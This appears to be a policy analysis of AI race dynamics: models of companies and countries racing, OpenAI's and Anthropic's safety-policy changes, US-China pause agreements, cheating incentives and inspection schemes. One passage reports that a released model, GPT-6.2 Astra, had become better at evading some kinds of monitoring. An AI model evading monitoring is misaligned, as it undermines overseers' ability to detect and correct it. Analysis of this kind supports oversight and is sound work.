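Suppose four companies are racing, each with an equal chance of winning. There is a 60% chance of a catastrophe, in which case every company loses 100, including any that dropped out. Otherwise, the winner gains 200. A company that races can expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it can expect −60, so it does better by racing even though it expects a loss. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that companies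 would suffer the catastrophe either way, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This helps explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the model, when there are few companies, giving each one more resources can make AI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. Tight limits on compute could therefore make AI less safe in a small industry, although they would still slow development.

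### How much one careful company can achieve

UChicago Harris reports that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates by how much, using the 18-month scenario with a 75% risk. Three companies each put 50% of their compute into capabilities research. If one cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%.

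| Who slows down | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One company, to 0.06% of its compute | 57% |
| All three, to 0.06% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if every company adopted it. When one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two speed up if the prize for winning is worth less than three times what each company would keep without the prize.

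Holding back may also put a company further behind its rivals as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers charity, points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If AI could do all of a rival's research, the same pause might put the company several months behind.

Gan's figures can't show that competition is the reason companies move so fast today. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capabilities research, and sets the reward for arriving early to produce that result. In the model, the gap between racing and a common rule has two causes. Companies compete for the reward, and each company ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, competition for the reward explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes.

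*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and more immediate money, but built up a risk that reached at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behavior, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk all influenced unsafe choices. The results give some support to the idea that competition encourages unsafe development, although each player risked only their own payoff, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm careful companies.

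### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

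- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

80,000 Hours paraphrases this clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out the conditions. Those conditions make the clause much narrower, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The internal group that reviews safeguards also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore affect that decision even if OpenAI never uses the clause.

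The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, they gain less from a second model that offers the same help. But a second misaligned model adds its own danger. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is nearly 10%. OpenAI could reasonably use the clause for some biological risks, but a rival's recklessness does not justify less careful monitoring of OpenAI's own agents.

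### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic largely dropped this commitment in February 2026.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hadn't arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The race models predict this sort of behavior, in which a company cuts back on safety because of what it expects its rivals to do.

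The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation to the industry. Its plans fall well short of its recommendation for AI that can automate AI research, which calls for a strong argument that even the most powerful governments couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, alignment tests and outside review, but says it can't commit to everything it thinks safety requires unless its competitors do the same.

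Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the change besides competition. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A RAND report had found that the highest level of security against state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

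*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new policy, points out that earlier versions had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises Anthropic wouldn't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair, and they mean that a voluntary commitment is a poor substitute for a rule, since a company can revise it when keeping it becomes expensive.

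### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, and his November essay describes how this works in hiring. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

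Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Publication also helps, by letting other companies copy safety methods and better informing the public about the risks. Amodei admits that all this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

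Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented example. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in September 2023. Some companies also installed filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic concedes that the policy's thresholds did much less to create agreement about the risks, and that governments moved slowly.

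Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to start a "race to the top" on safety, and draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because the safety practices at that "top" are still woefully inadequate. Anthropic could also set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts. Mowshowitz likes the hiring tactic but suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits want.

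Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out, or why it would then stop. This matters more now that Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good a careful newcomer has to do. In the model, two racing companies run a 53% risk of catastrophe and three run a 75% risk. A company that turned a two-way race into a three-way one would have to cut the whole industry's hazard by about 45% just to undo the harm of joining. The required cut would actually be larger, because companies in the model race faster when AI becomes safer. Copied safety frameworks alone are very unlikely to have had that large an effect. The calculation doesn't apply to a company already at the frontier, whose case for leaving depends on what its rivals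 would do with its customers and staff.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies." Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. Hubinger shared many of Coxon's fears but stayed.

Amodei's account of hiring supports both choices. If companies change their practices to attract people who care about safety, those people have bargaining power, and they can use it by refusing to work for a careless company. But if they all leave the industry, companies no longer have to compete for them. Threatening to leave unless the company meets a specific demand may therefore achieve more than resigning quietly.

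Another argument for employees to stay, similar to Anthropic's case against pausing alone, is that the people who remained would be less careful. How strong this argument is depends on the job. Someone who can stop a dangerous release may be very hard to replace, while a safety researcher whose warnings managers ignore gives up little influence by leaving. People who leave could also ease the shortage of qualified outside auditors. Staff who improve capabilities have the weakest reason to stay, because their daily work speeds up the race whatever they believe about safety.

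### What would count as evidence

Competition has defeated safety before. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the case of Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, even though it needed a regulator's approval to sell the plane.

The clearest evidence that the same thing was happening in AI would be a company weakening a safeguard after a rival's release and citing the rival as the reason. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change under its clause, so outsiders could count these changes. They could also check whether companies test models for less time when a competitor is about to launch. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were released within minutes of each other, which looks like a race, but only internal records could show whether either company cut its testing short.

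Supporters of the race to the top need examples of rivals copying a burdensome practice and keeping it even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Published frameworks are weak evidence because they take little effort to write and are easy to revise. Embedded evaluators are better evidence, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks and no law required it to. But OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than it had promised, so the practice became weaker as it spread.

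OpenAI's costly pauses in August and September are harder to explain with the simple race model. Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain them if the summer's incidents convinced OpenAI that the danger was greater than it had thought. Anthropic's six-week delay fits the same explanation. The pauses were short, however, and OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it had become better at evading some kinds of monitoring. On present evidence, competition hasn't stopped companies from accepting losses for the sake of safety, but it limits how much they are willing to lose.

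### What a common rule would change

A binding rule would make each company more willing to slow down. In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the industry's total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule slowed all three companies equally, none would fall behind the others, and a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. The companies would then choose to take 69 months instead of 18, even if they cared only about their own profits. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the risk would fall from 75% to 47%.

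The White House Accord wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't address speed. Suppose its audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute. In the model, the companies would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capabilities research, and the risk would fall to 54%. The same amount of safety research under a common limit on capabilities research would reduce it to 4%. The model exaggerates the companies' response, since it ignores the revenue they would lose by leaving no compute to serve customers. Still, supporters of speed under outside accountability have to consider that safer methods may encourage companies to go faster and lose part of the benefit.

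A common limit would still need inspection, because a company that secretly went faster would improve its chance of winning. Gan finds that this incentive would disappear, without limits on anyone's compute, if every company immediately published all its capabilities research, because nobody could then get ahead. That seems unrealistic, since companies would keep some work private and foreign rivals would get whatever they published.

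American companies can't simply agree to such a limit, because courts could treat them as a cartel restricting output. Mergers would leave fewer racers, which may sometimes help, according to both the 2013 model and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but antitrust law exists largely to prevent that kind of concentration. A law firm that Gan cites says even the Accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

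Companies run less antitrust risk by agreeing on shared standards than by agreeing to limit their speed. Justice Department guidance says qualifying joint research and standard-setting fall under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies are unlikely to pass that test by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said such arguments should be made to Congress. Competitors may lawfully lobby Congress together, so OpenAI and Anthropic can jointly ask for a speed limit, though they might break the law if they agreed on one themselves.

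## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival country?

A binding American rule could hold every company in the United States to the same pace, but it wouldn't apply in China. This is why Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins", rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he also thought winning would help deal with AI's risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

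Many people who want a slowdown also fear that it would hand the lead to a rival country. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". According to The Indian Express, he doesn't want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones are free to keep advancing. The two sides disagree about whether a slowdown would let China take the lead, which depends on what China would do and how long it would need to catch up.

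### Beijing's answer

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". It accused him of wanting to stifle China's development before opening conditional talks about a slowdown, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*.

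That description of Amodei's plan is hostile, but it puts the steps in the right order. He wants to keep the export controls, and he argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. Chinese officials have reason to distrust an offer that begins by weakening their position.

However, Guo didn't directly address the proposal to slow down, so his answer is poor evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown on equal terms. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." During the visit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. As long as Washington refuses to slow down, Beijing doesn't have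 to say whether it would slow down too.

### How far ahead the United States is

One measure of the American lead is how many months ago American models matched today's best Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts this gap at about four to eight months, based on judgment rather than measurement. On METR's current trend, a six-month lead means American models can handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can. The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. That report and the estimated gap can both be right, because results depend on the test and public comparisons leave out models that companies keep for their own use.

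America's lead also depends on how much China can copy. Chinese companies use methods discovered in America, and some train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities in this way. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China, though only four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

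Domestic pacing would slow China too, for the same reason. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing to superhuman AI might let China steal it soon after the United States built it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could have a larger lead when it mattered most.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

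In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a rival that advances both by its own research and by copying the leader. In the simplest version, where the rival's own research is steady, it closes the gap at a monthly speed of

a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of that gap it can close each month by copying.

If a rival starts 100 points behind and at first closes 3.4 points a month through its own research and 13.2 by copying, it would catch up in about six months at that pace. It actually takes twelve months, because copying slows as the gap shrinks. Once half the gap is gone, copying closes only 6.6 points a month, and near the end the rival must rely almost entirely on its own research.

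Gan takes the twelve months from the AI Futures Project's estimate and uses them to infer how much the rival must be copying. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying accounts for 81% of the rival's initial progress. If China depends less on copying than this, the United States has less time. A rival that was equally far behind but kept pace entirely through its own research would catch a halted leader in six months.

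A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. In Gan's scenario that research is slow, so the leader could cut its capabilities research from 50% of its compute to just under 1% and never lose the lead. But by the end the rival would be nearly level, and could overtake the leader if the leader had misjudged the rival's progress.

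### When a safer leader makes the world less safe

Staying ahead isn't enough to keep people safe, because a catastrophe could start in either country. Gan applies several American pacing rules to the 18-month scenario with a 75% domestic risk, while a rival keeps racing. In this scenario, the rival gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

| What the leader does | Risk of a catastrophe anywhere | Starting with the leader | Starting with the rival | Total risk if danger lasts until both finish |
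|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for a year and works on safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

If there were no rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. With a rival, both rules make the world less safe than a race does. They slow the leader most near the end, when its models are already very dangerous. The rival then has time to reach nearly the same level by copying, and the world has two dangerous programs instead of one. An early pause avoids most of this because both countries have weaker models for all or most of the delay.

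The first total in the table assumes that all danger ends when either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can stop the other's program. Trump makes a similar assumption when he says that winning would help deal with the risks. Even with that assumption, pausing for a year is far safer than racing in this scenario, and the leader still finishes first.

If the rival's program also stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk is high whether American companies pause or race. The best remedy may be to make the rival safer. If the rival adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a year-long American pause would fall from 94% to 47%. American companies therefore have a good reason to publish their safety methods, even while they protect the methods that make models more capable.

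### Why an agreement weakens with time

In this model, the United States can pause alone for only about a year before the rival overtakes it. If both countries pause and keep working on safety, neither falls behind, so they can wait longer. If the first country to finish ends the danger, the risk is 27% after a one-year mutual pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. If it doesn't, the risk is still 79% after a two-year mutual pause.

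But either country might cheat, and cheating gets easier the longer the pause lasts. Chips keep accumulating, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and makes faster progress. A rival that cheated from the start would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it began cheating after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries wouldn't have changed.

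Gan uses a simple game to find out when an agreement can hold. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep their word and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 points, while one that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. The less time inspectors have, the harder they must look to reach that figure. At the start, adequate monitoring costs each country 0.86 points. Halving the available time doubles the cost, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The agreement fails when the cheating rival needs less than 6.9 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

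| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The honest country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader and works without copying | Never |

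Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost as long as the planned three-year pause. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the leading country restarts.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the point values, including the points lost to monitoring, for illustration, and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Catching 32% of attempts to cheat is also a low standard, since about two out of three would succeed. A government that insisted on catching 90% would have to give up about 5.2 points at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

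The agreement may also be less stable if the danger is greater. When Gan assigns the governments the scenario's own 80% risk from racing, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the honest country would rather keep waiting than restart its own program, so its threat to restart if the other cheats isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes the threat believable later. At every date, both countries could still end up racing because each expects the other to.

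The general point is much more reliable than the dates. If a pause doesn't limit chip production, then the longer it lasts, the less time each country has to respond to a secret program. Negotiators who want a long agreement should therefore limit the growth of compute as well as its use, or plan for inspections to become stricter every year.

### Export controls as a way to gain time

The United States already tries to slow China's growth in compute. It restricts sales of the most advanced chips but allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, under license, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the restrictions on advanced AI chips would continue. Amodei also wants action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use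 of data centers abroad.

In Gan's model, these measures delay the rival modestly. Cutting the speed of the rival's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it copies the leader lengthens it more, to 14.9. If the leader used all the extra time for a longer pause, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 24% with either restriction on research and to 18% with the restriction on copying. Gan doesn't estimate how difficult each measure would be, but the comparison suggests that guarding against theft and distillation deserves at least as much attention as restricting chips.

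Export controls can both help and hurt an agreement. They keep the rival's compute low, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But a country that expects to do badly in a race has less to gain from a deal that preserves the existing balance, and more to gain from cheating. If the leader could expect 55% of the control over the future after a race instead of 50%, Gan's agreement would fail at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Controls therefore help most if the United States uses the time to negotiate and offers China enough to make keeping an agreement worthwhile.

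### How inspectors could check

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Amodei thinks compliance with a full global pause would be extremely hard to verify. He would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and mandatory tests before release, and later try for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

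Choussat and Khoja are more optimistic. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), they propose that China and the United States send inspectors into each other's AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, code, work logs and records of compute use. AI agents could search this material for possible violations.

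Many of the records inspectors would need already exist, since companies log their experiments and often record what employees do on their computers. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, inspectors could start by asking what each of the jobs that use the most compute is for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop the agents from starting training runs.

Inspectors inside known companies can't see a secret data center, so Choussat and Khoja propose counting chips as well. A few suppliers make nearly all advanced chips. Governments could compare those suppliers' production and sales records with the compute that each country declares, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for any chips that are unaccounted for.

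The chip count would have to be very accurate. In Gan's scenario, the rival's own research is only as productive as the leader's would be with less than 2% of the leader's compute. If that is realistic, a government that hid a small fraction of the world's chips could secretly continue such a program and copy the rest from the paused leader. Large data centers are hard to hide, but 2% of a very large number of chips might fit in several ordinary-looking buildings.

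Skeptics also doubt that governments would let foreign inspectors see so much. They want devices that confirm what a chip is doing without revealing trade secrets. Such devices aren't yet secure against a state, which could extract their cryptographic keys or use lasers to change individual bits of data. Proving that they work could take years of research.

Choussat and Khoja reply that little secrecy is left to protect. Employees move between companies and publish their work, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. This is a good answer for a mutual pause, in which neither country is supposed to use what it learns, but a weaker one if the agreement collapses, because the country with better methods will have given them away and lost some of its lead. Gan's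 model leaves this loss out of its monitoring cost, so governments may value inspections less than it implies.

The AI Futures Project agrees that embedded auditors should be enough within one country, where a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers. To check on a foreign government, it wants devices such as network taps, which show what data passes between chips. It says that if these aren't prepared in advance, both countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while to be sure the other is complying. An agreement could probably start with human inspectors, but a government that relied on them alone for years would be taking a large risk.

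### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has written a full scenario for such an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race for it. AI continues to improve under supervision until 2035, when it is about as capable as top human experts. Both countries then pause for five years before continuing.

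During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Developers may train models only in audited facilities and must publish their research. Openness makes cheating easier to notice and discourages capabilities research.

If compute doubled every six months during the five-year pause, each country would have about a thousand times as much at the end. In Gan's model, a secret program started then could do research 32 times as fast as one started when the pause began. The plan's designers recognize this problem and propose "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to prevent a sudden race using all the unused chips if the agreement breaks down.

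Some readers think the plan restricts the wrong thing. One commenter in the forum discussion argues that if researchers can publish freely, somebody will probably find a method so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware. That commenter would let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. A defender of the plan replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. Another reader points out that under this proposal both governments would know the efficient method, and either could use it without the other finding out.

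Another commenter would let research on methods continue but sharply limit the supply of chips, which might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Gan's analysis gives some support to this version, because a cheating government would have less compute to cheat with. But limiting chips would also give up many of the benefits of today's AI, since the same chips run AI services for customers.

### What the two governments have agreed

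The official agreements so far are much smaller. On September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China about the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said each country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

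Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty like Plan A is very unlikely while he is president.

A hotline carries only what a government chooses to report, so it doesn't verify anything. It could still make later agreements more durable by helping governments respond to violations faster. In Gan's example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. To be useful in an emergency, the hotline also needs rules about what each side must report and how soon. Even then, a government can't warn anyone about an incident that the company involved hasn't noticed.
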